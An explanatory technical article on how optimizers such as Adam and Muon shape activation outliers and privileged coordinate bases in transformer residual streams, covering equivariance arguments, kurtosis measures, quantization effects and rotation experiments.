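# How the choice of optimizer affects activation outliers and learned representations in neural networks

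## Background: optimizers, coordinates and activation outliers

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are arranged in matrices. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on example data. At each step, the training software computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and an optimizer uses it to update the parameters. Adam and its variant AdamW have been the usual optimizers for large models for about a decade. Since 2024, several laboratories have switched to Muon, a newer optimizer, mainly because it reaches the same loss with less computation.

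The choice of optimizer also affects the internals of the trained network. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. In transformers trained with Adam, a few places in that list usually hold values many times larger than the rest. These outliers make it harder to run a model in low-precision arithmetic, which saves computation. They are also mathematically odd, because nothing in a transformer's design obviously favours one place in the list over another. A leading explanation is that the outliers come from Adam scaling each parameter's update separately. If so, optimizers that do not do this should produce fewer outliers.

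### The residual stream and its coordinates

The layers of a transformer communicate through a vector called the residual stream. Each token has one, and its length d is the width of the model. An embedding matrix supplies the starting value. Each layer then reads the vector through one weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another weight matrix. After the last layer an output matrix, usually called the language-model head, converts the vector into scores for the next token. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, a layer performs the step

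x ← x + B f(Ax)

where A is the matrix that reads, B is the matrix that writes, and f is the computation in between.

The individual coordinates of x should be arbitrary. For any rotation matrix R (so RᵀR is the identity), we can replace x by Rx, A by ARᵀ and B by RB. The input to f is still Ax, because ARᵀRx = Ax, and the layer's output is rotated by R, matching the rotated stream. If we also rotate the embedding matrix and the head, the model gives the same output for every input, even though the coordinates of the residual stream have changed.

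*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) makes the point more generally, with any full-rank linear map in place of R. Normalization narrows this to rotations, because a transformer normally divides the vector by its root-mean-square size before each layer uses it, and a rotation preserves that size while a general linear map does not. Two details of common normalization layers depend on the coordinates. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), and most normalization layers multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. After training, one can fold the gains into the next weight matrix, so they do not invalidate the argument about what the model computes. During training, however, each gain is a parameter tied to one coordinate.

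A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The hidden neurons inside a layer have one by design, because the layer applies the nonlinear function f to each number separately, and a rotation just before f would change the result. The residual stream has no such operation, so we would expect the model to represent a feature of the text along a roughly random direction, which puts about 1/√d of the feature's size into each coordinate in a model of width d. In a model of width 1,000, a feature of size 30 would add roughly 0.95 to a typical coordinate. But Tim Dettmers found coordinates in real transformers with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate, so something in the architecture or the training must treat some coordinates differently.

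### Outlier features and massive activations

The word "outlier" covers two phenomena. An outlier feature is a coordinate whose activations are much larger than those of other coordinates across most tokens. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, as a neuron whose activation magnitude greatly exceeds the average over the network's width. A massive activation is an extreme value at only a few tokens, usually the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop.

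The activations of one layer can be arranged in a table with a row for every token and a column for every coordinate. An outlier feature is a whole column of large values, while a massive activation is a single enormous value. Both can occur in the same model and even in the same column, but they need not have the same cause. Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention although they carry little information. A training change that removes outlier features may leave massive activations in place, so a claim that an optimizer "removes outliers" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

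### How SGD, Adam and Muon change a matrix

Let W be one weight matrix, G the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of a step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts the gradient:

W ← W − ηG

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, set out its rule and Muon's side by side. With M for the average gradient and N for the average squared gradient, Adam computes

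M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

N ← β₂N + (1 − β₂)(G ⊙ G)

W ← W − η M̂ / (√N̂ + ε)

Here ⊙ denotes multiplication, which acts entry by entry, as do the division and the square root. The constants β₁ and β₂, between 0 and 1, set how slowly the averages change. Because both averages start at zero, the rule uses the corrected values M̂ = M/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and N̂ = N/(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW uses the same rule but also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which is called weight decay.

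Because Adam divides by √N̂, a parameter whose gradients are always small moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large. At the first step, M̂ equals G and N̂ equals G ⊙ G, so apart from ε every entry of the update is +1 or −1, the sign of the gradient. Theorists often study this sign update in place of Adam because it is much simpler. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) does so in its proofs. The sign update only approximates Adam, since later in training Adam's averages also depend on earlier gradients.

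*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) groups Adam with RMSProp, AdaFactor and AdaGrad, all of which treat the parameters as one long vector and rescale its entries one by one. This is called diagonal preconditioning because it is the same as multiplying the vector by a diagonal matrix.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the matrix as a whole. It accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix, M ← μM + G, where μ is typically 0.95. Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how strongly M stretches each direction. Muon drops S and steps along what remains:

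W ← W − ηUVᵀ

All nonzero singular values of the step are then equal to one, and UVᵀ is the polar factor of M, written polar(M). A few directions usually dominate a gradient matrix. SGD moves mostly along those, whereas an orthogonalized update moves equally far along every direction with a nonzero singular value.

Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it by the Newton–Schulz iteration. As Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe it, the procedure first divides M by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and then repeats

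X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each repetition leaves the directions alone and sends every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. These constants make small values grow fast, at the price of accuracy: a singular value of exactly 1 goes to 0.70. Lingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*, gives 0.7 to 1.3 as the usual range of the result. Very small singular values may not get there at all. Five repetitions multiply them by at most 3.4445⁵, or about 485, so a value that starts at 0.0001 ends near 0.05. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large Chinese models, describes a more exact version with eight steps of this kind and two more with constants 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which settle the values at 1.

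Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI made Muon practical for large models with two adjustments. One rescales the update. If W has shape A × B and M has full rank, the squared entries of UVᵀ add up to the smaller of A and B, so the entries have a root mean square of 1/√max(A, B), or 1/64 for a square matrix of width 4,096. A typical AdamW update has a root mean square of 0.2 to 0.4, so Liu and colleagues multiply Muon's update by 0.2√max(A, B) to match it, which lets them reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW.

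The other adjustment is weight decay. Muon does not by itself guarantee small activations, and without weight decay, the weights and layer outputs kept growing during long runs until the 16-bit number format lost accuracy. This growth is a different problem from outlier features because it concerns the overall size of the activations, whereas an outlier feature is large relative to its neighbours. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay ended at a lower loss than both plain Muon and AdamW.

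Shampoo and SOAP, two optimizers related to Muon, come up repeatedly in the literature on outliers. In *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, kvfrans compares Muon with a form of Shampoo that multiplies the gradient G by L^(−1/4) on the left and R^(−1/4) on the right, where L and R accumulate GGᵀ and GᵀG. If L and R use only the current gradient, the result is exactly UVᵀ. Vyas and colleagues proposed SOAP in 2024 to stabilize Shampoo. SOAP runs Adam in the axes given by the eigenvectors of L and R instead of the axes in which the weights are stored.

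### Equivariance, with numbers

An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same model as ordinary training. Many papers call such an optimizer "rotation-invariant". For a single step, Lau and Su require that the optimizer's output rotate in the same way as its input.

Rotating the coordinate axes can change a sign update, but it doesn't change an SGD update. For the gradient (3, 1), the sign update is (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, the same gradient has coordinates (2.83, −1.41). The sign update is then (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The loss and gradient are the same in both calculations, but the first update moves diagonally and the second moves along a single original axis. SGD gives (3, 1) in both cases because it uses the gradient itself as the update.

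Muon produces the same update whether or not the axes are turned. As a matrix with one column, (3, 1) has a single singular value, its length √10 ≈ 3.16. Orthogonalizing it therefore means dividing by this length, which gives (0.95, 0.32). In the turned axes, the same operation gives (0.89, −0.45), which becomes (0.95, 0.32) when turned back.

The general proof for matrices takes two lines. Let Q and R be rotations and let G = USVᵀ. Then QGR = (QU)S(RᵀV)ᵀ. Since QU and RᵀV still have perpendicular unit columns, this is a singular value decomposition of QGR, and the polar factor is

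polar(QGR) = QU(RᵀV)ᵀ = QUVᵀR = Q polar(G) R

The Newton–Schulz approximation has the same property even when it is inaccurate. Replacing X with QXR turns XXᵀ into Q(XXᵀ)Qᵀ, so each term of the polynomial is multiplied by Q on the left and R on the right, and the initial step divides by a norm that rotations preserve. Momentum and weight decay only add and scale matrices, so they preserve the property too. Therefore, for the matrices it trains, Muon takes equivalent steps throughout a run regardless of the axes used for the residual stream, provided that the initial weights are rotated too. Shampoo and SOAP also have this property because they take their axes from the gradients, which rotate with the parameters.

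Adam fails the equivariance test for general rotations but passes it when the coordinates are only reordered or their signs flipped, since its update changes in the same way. It therefore treats coordinates 17 and 18 alike, but treats the stored axes differently from the directions between them. This is how Adam can create a privileged basis in the residual stream. Failing equivariance does not by itself imply large outliers, or show how strong the effect is in a real model.

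A model "trained with Muon" has nearly always been trained with a second optimizer too. In *Muon optimizer*, the documentation of the original code, Jordan tells users to apply Muon only to the internal weight matrices and to use AdamW for embeddings, output heads, and all scalar and vector parameters. Liu and colleagues follow this division. *DeepSeek-V4* also kept AdamW for the embedding, the prediction head, the normalization weights, and some biases and gating factors. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) adds Mamba's convolution weights to these exceptions because they converged better with AdamW in experiments on models that mix attention with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention.

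These exceptions matter for outliers because the embedding matrix produces the first value of the residual stream and the head takes the last one as input. When AdamW trains both, it still treats the stored axes specially at the two ends of the network, and the gains of the normalization layers add some special treatment in between. A few remaining outliers in a Muon-trained model are therefore weak evidence against the view that Adam contributes to outliers.

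The embedding and the head can be trained without Adam. Lau and Su point out that the rows and columns of an embedding matrix have different symmetries. The rows belong to separate tokens, so they can be reordered, but there is no reason to rotate them into each other. The columns belong to the coordinates of the residual stream, which can be rotated freely. Dividing each row of the update by its length respects both symmetries. In their pretraining runs, which included dense models and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), replacing AdamW with updates of this kind on the embedding and the head lowered the final validation loss, modestly in a small dense model and more clearly in a larger one.

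### Measuring outliers

The simplest measure is a count of large values. Elhage and colleagues first used a threshold of 6, following Dettmers, but the count above any fixed threshold depends on the overall scale of a model's activations, and most later work uses ratios. Several different ratios share the same name, which makes the literature confusing.

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The standard formula subtracts the mean, then divides the average fourth power by the square of the average second power. Elhage and colleagues apply it to the coordinates of one token's activation vector and average the result over many tokens. They reason that a random direction in a space of many dimensions looks, up to its length, like a list of independent samples from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If each feature lies along a random direction, the activation vector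 is a sum of such lists, so it is also Gaussian and has a kurtosis of 3. A clearly higher value is therefore a sign of a privileged basis. A value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features themselves may happen to follow a Gaussian. Other papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3 and is therefore 0 for a Gaussian.

The kurtosis of He and colleagues is a different quantity. They first compute, for each coordinate j, the root-mean-square activation sⱼ over all tokens. Then they take

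(average of sⱼ⁴) / (average of sⱼ²)²

where both averages run over the d coordinates. The minimum is 1, when all coordinates are equally large, and the maximum is d, which the measure approaches when one coordinate dwarfs the rest. They also use the max-median ratio (MMR), the largest absolute activation in a token's vector divided by the median one, usually averaged over tokens. Its minimum is 1 and it has no upper limit.

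The table applies all four to two simple cases of width 1,000. In the Gaussian case every coordinate has the same typical size. In the outlier case every token has one coordinate of size 30 and 999 coordinates of size 1, about half of them negative.

| Measure | Gaussian case | Outlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis | 3 | about 224 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | about 221 |
| Kurtosis of He and colleagues | about 1 | about 225 |
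| Max-median ratio | about 5 | 30 |

A "kurtosis of 3" can therefore mean no outliers, a moderate imbalance between coordinates, or (as excess kurtosis) tails noticeably heavier than a Gaussian's. The kurtosis figures in the right-hand column agree partly by luck. If all 1,000 entries are positive, the standard formula subtracts a mean of about 1 and per-token kurtosis rises to 998, while the measure of He and colleagues stays at 225. Width also affects the result. In a model of width 4,096, the same outlier of size 30 gives about 134 on their measure. Readers can compare numbers between models of the same width within a paper, but hardly ever between papers.

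The measures also differ in how they respond to massive activations. Suppose every activation has size 1, except that one token out of 1,000 has the value 1,000 in one coordinate. The root-mean-square size of that coordinate is 31.6, and the pooled kurtosis used by He and colleagues is about 250, slightly higher than for the outlier feature above. The average MMR and the average per-token kurtosis are both only about 2. Either an outlier feature or a massive activation can make the pooled kurtosis large, so telling which one a model has requires a second measure or a look at individual tokens.

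### Rounding to fewer bits

Engineers care about outliers mostly because of quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Training usually uses 16 or 32 bits per number. Storing them in 8 or 4 bits saves memory and, on suitable hardware, speeds up the matrix multiplications that take most of a model's computing time. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and activations, and W4A4 means 4-bit weights and activations.

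Absmax rounding, the most basic quantization method, divides the largest absolute value in a vector by the largest available integer to get a step size, then rounds every entry to the nearest multiple of that step. Signed 4-bit integers used symmetrically run from −7 to 7, and 8-bit integers from −127 to 127.

The vector from the table has 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 30. In 4 bits the step is 30/7, or about 4.3. An entry of size 1 is less than a quarter of a step, so all 999 round to zero and the vector loses more than half of its squared length. Without the outlier, 4 bits would represent the remaining entries exactly. In 8 bits the step is 30/127, or about 0.24, and the entries of size 1 become 0.94, an error of about 6 percent.

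Outliers also make the next matrix multiplication less accurate. He and colleagues explain that each output of a layer is a sum of d products, one for each coordinate, and that a low-precision sum is inaccurate when its terms differ widely in size. Finer scaling reduces the harm. In the MXFP4 format, for example, each block of 32 numbers has its own scale, so an outlier reduces the precision of at most the 31 other numbers in its block. The harm from outliers therefore depends on the rounding method as well as the model.

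Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the values in a trained model, with at most light calibration. Quantization-aware training (QAT) applies the rounding in the forward pass while training continues, so the weights adapt to it. QAT usually computes gradients as though there were no rounding. A PTQ test measures how well a model's existing activations tolerate rounding, but a QAT result also depends on how well the model could adapt, so it can be good even if the outliers were large to begin with.

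### Large models trained with Muon

Muon spread quickly once there was evidence that it worked beyond small models. Liu and colleagues estimated from scaling experiments that Muon needs about 52 percent of AdamW's training computation to reach the same performance, and they trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Muon also needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. Five months later, Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) described a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its optimizer, MuonClip, adds QK-clip to Muon to counter training instability, and the run finished without any loss spikes.

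Other Chinese laboratories also adopted Muon. Zhipu AI confirmed, according to the PyTorch project, that it pretrained both GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two DeepSeek models trained with Muon, one with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens and one with 284 billion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) presented Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that uses Per-Head Muon, a variant that optimizes each attention head separately. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* compares Muon directly with AdamW on models of 30 billion parameters (3 trillion tokens) and 72 billion parameters (1 trillion tokens). At both sizes, Muon matched or beat AdamW on downstream tests, with the clearest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. Muon also kept improving with larger batches where AdamW did not.

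This record shows that Muon can train models of the largest size. It is much less useful as evidence about outliers, because the flagship models differ from their predecessors in many ways at once. DeepSeek-V4, for example, also has a new form of residual connection, new attention layers and a built-in substitute for attention sinks, any of which could change the activations. Low-precision use of these models is also limited evidence, because their weights could adapt to the rounding during training. DeepSeek applied 4-bit QAT to the expert weights and part of the attention mechanism, and Kimi trained K3 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward.

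## What theory predicts about Adam and outliers

Part of the optimizer's effect on outliers can be derived mathematically, without comparing large models. A short proof gives conditions under which no coordinate of the residual stream can be special, and Adam violates one of them. Existing theorems only partly explain why Adam then makes a few coordinates so large.

### The symmetry argument

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model, and Rθ for the same parameters after a rotation R of the residual stream. The argument needs three conditions, each for every rotation R:

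1. The architecture gives θ and Rθ the same outputs, and therefore the same loss.
2. The random initialization is as likely to produce Rθ as θ.
3. The optimizer is rotation-equivariant, so if training from θ ends at θ*, training from Rθ ends at Rθ*.

A training run and its rotated copy have equally likely starting points. Equivariance keeps them rotated copies of each other throughout training, so their final models are equally likely too. The distribution of trained models therefore has no preferred direction. Coordinate 17 can be rotated into any other direction, so its activations cannot be systematically larger than those along a random direction.

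In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) formalized this argument for fully connected networks. They rotated the input data instead of an internal stream, but the proof works the same way. If a single update respects the rotation, then by induction the whole run does. For SGD with momentum, the proof requires the first layer's starting weights to be independent Gaussians and any weight penalty to depend on the sum of the squared weights. The weights must be Gaussian because no other distribution of independent entries keeps its form under every rotation. For Adam, the same proof covers only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates.

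An equivariant optimizer can still produce a direction in which activations are very large, but that direction will be random relative to the coordinates. In a model of width 1,000, a direction of size 30 adds only about 3 even to the coordinate most closely aligned with it. The chance that any single coordinate receives at least half of the direction's size is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. Caples, who studied the question with Rob Neuhaus, says that SGD does not push features away from the coordinates, but that random initialization is exceedingly unlikely to put them there. Caples therefore guesses that a privileged basis created by Adam would survive a later switch to SGD.

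The argument also limits the kurtosis measure of He and colleagues. Scale the activations so that their mean square is 1, and let C be the d × d matrix of average products between coordinates. Its diagonal entries are the sⱼ² in their formula, and they add up to d. If the axes are random relative to the activations, the expected kurtosis is

(d² + 2 tr(C²)) / (d(d + 2))

where tr(C²) is the sum of the squared entries of C. That sum cannot exceed d², so the expected kurtosis stays below 3 however large the largest direction is. He and colleagues measured values above 1,000 in a model trained with Adam. At least one of the three conditions must therefore fail badly in ordinary training.

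### Which conditions fail

Normalization breaks the condition on the architecture through its learned gains and LayerNorm's mean subtraction. These are unlikely to be the main cause of outliers, since He and colleagues still found large ones with a normalization layer that has neither. The condition on initialization often fails slightly too, because some common software draws starting weights from a uniform distribution, which changes shape under rotation.

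Both departures seem to matter little before training. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of the other, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. At initialization, correlations were about 0.003 higher with the original axes than with the rotated ones, a difference not distinguishable from zero. By the end of training the difference was about 0.014, and it had grown at all five model sizes. The preference for coordinates therefore arises mostly during training. This does not by itself implicate Adam, because normalization gains all start at 1 and can also favour coordinates only once training has changed them.

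The elementwise nonlinearity inside each layer fixes the axes of the hidden neurons but not those of the residual stream, because rotating the stream leaves the neurons' input unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can match exactly up to a change of residual basis while no coordinate of one corresponds to a coordinate of the other. The residual coordinates of independently trained models therefore need not agree, even if the models converge on the same hidden neurons.

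Adam could connect the two sets of axes because it scales every entry of the writing matrix separately, and each entry links one hidden neuron to one residual coordinate. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual coordinate that receives most of its input from a few hidden neurons might take on those neurons' response patterns. They did not test this, and their models cannot be used to compare optimizers.

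The clearest failure is in the optimizer itself. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, determined which update rules are equivariant. Suppose an update depends only on the current gradient matrix G. It respects every rotation applied on the right of G exactly when it has the form

H(GGᵀ)G

where H is some matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. This covers the matrices that read the residual stream, and a mirror-image form covers those that write to it. For SGD, H is the identity. For Muon without momentum it is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), provided G has full rank. An update that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, such as taking its sign, never has this form when the matrix has at least two columns.

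Singh's equivariant rules include SGD, Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", which divides the whole update by a single number computed from the average squared gradient. Adam therefore loses the symmetry because it gives each entry its own scale, not because its step sizes are adaptive.

Adam's dependence on the axes is large enough to change what a transformer learns, although the experiments that show this did not measure outliers. Singh tested a related symmetry inside attention heads, where the query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product. Rotating both matrices together changes neither the product nor the model's outputs. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by such a rotation. Under Adam, the two copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent relative to their size.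 The copies stayed together under SGD and scalar-Adam. Under Muon they eventually separated, but no further than two runs did when their starting weights differed by about one part in ten million. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) also lists attention-head rotations among the symmetries that Adam breaks.

### The solutions that sign descent and Muon prefer

Many problems have more than one solution with zero loss, and an optimizer's tendency to reach particular ones is called its implicit bias. Qu and colleagues worked out this bias for linear regression on a single example, where the task is to find a matrix W with Wx = y by minimizing ½‖Wx − y‖². They modeled Adam as sign descent and Muon as exact orthogonalization without momentum. Both start from W = 0 and use step sizes that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity.

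Sign descent converges to

W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of x. Among all solutions, this one has the smallest max-norm, meaning that its largest absolute entry is as small as possible. Muon converges to

W = yxᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

where ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length of x. This solution has the smallest spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of W.

For x = (3, 1) and y = 1, any pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a solution. The gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1), but sign descent turns it into a multiple of (1, 1), so weights that start at zero move along the diagonal until they reach (0.25, 0.25). Muon rescales the gradient without changing its direction and ends at (0.3, 0.1).

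| | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Largest entry | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Spectral norm | 0.354 | 0.316 |

The example shows that sign descent depends on the axes. If we express the same problem in axes rotated by 45 degrees, sign descent converges to a solution that is (0.33, 0) in the original coordinates, while Muon still reaches (0.3, 0.1).

However, the theorem does not by itself explain outliers. An explanation would need some entries to become much larger than others, but sign descent reaches the flatter solution, with both weights equal. The theorem also concerns the entries of a weight matrix, whereas outliers are a property of activations. The result does not distinguish Muon from plain gradient descent either, since gradient descent starting from zero also moves along (3, 1) and ends at (0.3, 0.1). With one training example, the gradient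 has only one nonzero singular value, so making all nonzero singular values equal changes only the length of the step. Equalizing them begins to matter only with several examples.

Flat updates could still build up an outlier over many steps if they are more consistent for some coordinates than for others. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 0.001 at every step while another's alternates between +1 and −1. Over 1,000 steps with learning rate η, SGD moves the first parameter by η, but Adam moves it by about 1,000η because it divides each gradient by its typical size. Neither optimizer moves the second parameter far. Adam can therefore amplify a weak but persistent gradient in one coordinate. This is a plausible cause of outliers, but the single-example theorem does not cover it, because in that setting the gradient keeps the same direction throughout training, so no parameter's gradient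 is more consistent than another's.

### Similar tokens leave room for outliers

He and colleagues approached the problem from the activations. Let X be the table of activations at one layer, with n tokens as rows and d coordinates as columns, scaled so that the mean square entry is 1. The matrix XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of tokens, and XᵀX contains the similarity of every pair of coordinates. The squared entries of these two matrices always have the same total. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are nsⱼ², so their squares add up to n²d times the kurtosis. It follows that

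n²d × kurtosis + (squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = (squared entries of XXᵀ)

where the brackets stand for sums.

The right-hand side grows as tokens become more alike. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, every token has the same activation vector, the right-hand side reaches n²d², and the kurtosis can be as large as d. He and colleagues use the term "poor signal propagation" for tokens becoming less distinct as they pass through the layers, and describe it as a pressure towards outliers.

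The paper also acknowledges that the argument is not fully rigorous, because the off-diagonal term can absorb the increase. An example with two tokens and two coordinates shows this. If both tokens have the vector (√2, 0), the kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two coordinates. If both have the vector (1, 1), the kurtosis is 1, the minimum. The tokens are equally similar in both cases, which differ only by a 45-degree rotation.

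The identity is more informative when combined with the symmetry argument. Take a model of width 1,000 in which all tokens have the same length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. With many tokens, the right-hand side is about 0.64n²d², so the identity allows a kurtosis of up to 640. If the axes are random relative to the activations, the expected kurtosis is only about 2.3. He and colleagues obtained the same figure in a different way. They proved that for Gaussian activations with independent coordinates and a correlation ρ between tokens, the kurtosis approaches 1 + 2ρ² as the number of tokens grows. Similarity between tokens therefore sets an upper limit on the kurtosis, and a model gets near that limit only if its large directions line up with coordinates.

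Their measurements fit this interpretation. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the one whose average token correlation peaked above 0.8. Under SOAP and a Shampoo-like optimizer, tokens were more similar than under Adam or AdaFactor, but kurtosis was lower because nearly all of the similarity appeared as correlations between coordinates. So similar tokens are not enough to produce outliers when the optimizer does not favour the coordinate axes.

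Adam may also make token embeddings more alike. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) argue that Adam's average squared gradient is one cause of anisotropic embeddings, which are token vectors that concentrate in certain directions. Such embeddings would raise the upper bound on kurtosis at the start of the network. If this is right, it also matters for Muon-trained models, because most of them still use AdamW for the embedding matrix.

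### How kurtosis grows during training

He and colleagues also tried to find out which part of each update increases the kurtosis. Suppose a training step changes an activation x by a small amount δ. Its fourth power then changes by

4x³δ + 6x²δ² + 4xδ³ + δ⁴

Since δ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the terms correspond to the first four powers of the learning rate. The linear term can be positive or negative, and it averages out if δ is positive as often as negative. The quadratic term is never negative, so it accumulates. If we halve the learning rate and take twice as many steps, the linear total stays about the same while the quadratic total halves.

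He and colleagues tracked the corresponding sums over all tokens and coordinates in 130-million-parameter models trained without momentum. In the standard transformer with AdamW, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in the fourth moment. This term was smaller with a lower learning rate, a larger ε in Adam's denominator, or SOAP. All three changes also reduced outliers, and the smaller quadratic term could explain why.

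When momentum was restored at the usual β₁ = 0.9, the linear term dominated instead of the quadratic term. This is understandable, because momentum makes successive steps point in similar directions, so the linear contributions no longer cancel. Nearly all large models use momentum, so the quadratic term cannot be the general explanation for their outliers.

Quadratic terms do not always raise kurtosis, because kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the square of the second, and these terms increase the second moment as well. If every coordinate received independent random changes of the same size, both moments would grow and the kurtosis would fall towards 1. Quadratic growth creates outliers only when the changes are concentrated in coordinates that are already large. He and colleagues found that the quadratic term was also large in their own transformer block without normalization layers,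 but the kurtosis stayed low because the linear term fell and the second moment rose. The breakdown shows which parts of the updates increase kurtosis, but not why some coordinates receive larger changes than others.

### Adam's speed and the coordinate axes

Other theoretical work examines whether Adam benefits from the particular coordinate axes it uses. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, found that randomly rotating the parameters slowed Adam's training of GPT-2 so much that it was slower than a version of SGD with one adaptive step size for all parameters.

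Their explanation depends on how they measure the curvature of the loss. Standard theory uses the largest curvature in any direction, which rotations do not change. Xie and colleagues instead measure distance between parameter settings by the largest change in any single parameter (the ℓ∞ norm), which suits an optimizer that moves all parameters by similar amounts. They estimate the relevant curvature by adding up the absolute values of the entries in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a two-parameter loss with curvature 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, this sum is 101. Rotating the loss by 45 degrees raises the sum to 200, although the largest curvature is still 100. The guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove for Adam weakens as this sum grows.

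Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested the explanation with several kinds of rotation. Rotating all parameters together slowed Adam by 16 percent on GPT-2 and by 96 percent on a vision transformer. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm. Rotating to axes from the singular value decomposition of each gradient matrix improved Adam's performance on GPT-2. The Hessian sum correctly predicted the effects of the full rotation and the singular-vector axes, but not of the rotations within a neuron. A better predictor was how nearly equal the singular values of Adam's updates were.

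This predictor connects Adam with Muon. In the axes of its own singular vectors, a gradient G = USVᵀ becomes the diagonal matrix S. If S has full rank, a sign update replaces its diagonal entries with ones, and rotating the result back to the original axes gives UVᵀ, which is Muon's update. Zhang and colleagues have not proved that more equal singular values cause faster training, but their results suggest that the axes in which the weights are stored are not the best ones available to Adam.

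Neither set of slowdowns shows that Adam benefits from the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating all parameters mixes weights from different layers and neurons, which the architecture distinguishes. Rotating only the residual stream leaves the loss function unchanged, apart from the details of normalization. If we insert a fixed rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, Adam solves the same problem with the same stored weights. Theory therefore predicts that the model should train equally well, and that outliers should appear along the axes of the stored weights but not in the coordinates of the rotated stream.

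## Rotation tests that pointed to Adam

Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with rotations of this kind in 2023, before most of the theory existed. They wanted to know why a few coordinates in released language models held very large values, a pattern that Tim Dettmers and others had reported the year before.

### Large values in a few fixed coordinates

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, looked for a way to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic. Simple rounding did little harm to a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but at 13 billion it raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) from 12.45 to 19.08. A handful of coordinates caused this, with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other.

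They called a coordinate an outlier if its magnitude was at least 6 in at least 25 percent of the layers and at least 6 percent of the token positions. They chose 6 because 8-bit rounding stopped harming the models once they kept every such coordinate in 16 bits. They examined ten models from three developers, each with its own training software, to rule out a software bug as the cause. The table shows seven of the ten, with the median value of each model's most common outlier.

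| Model | Parameters | Outlier coordinates | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| Meta | 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
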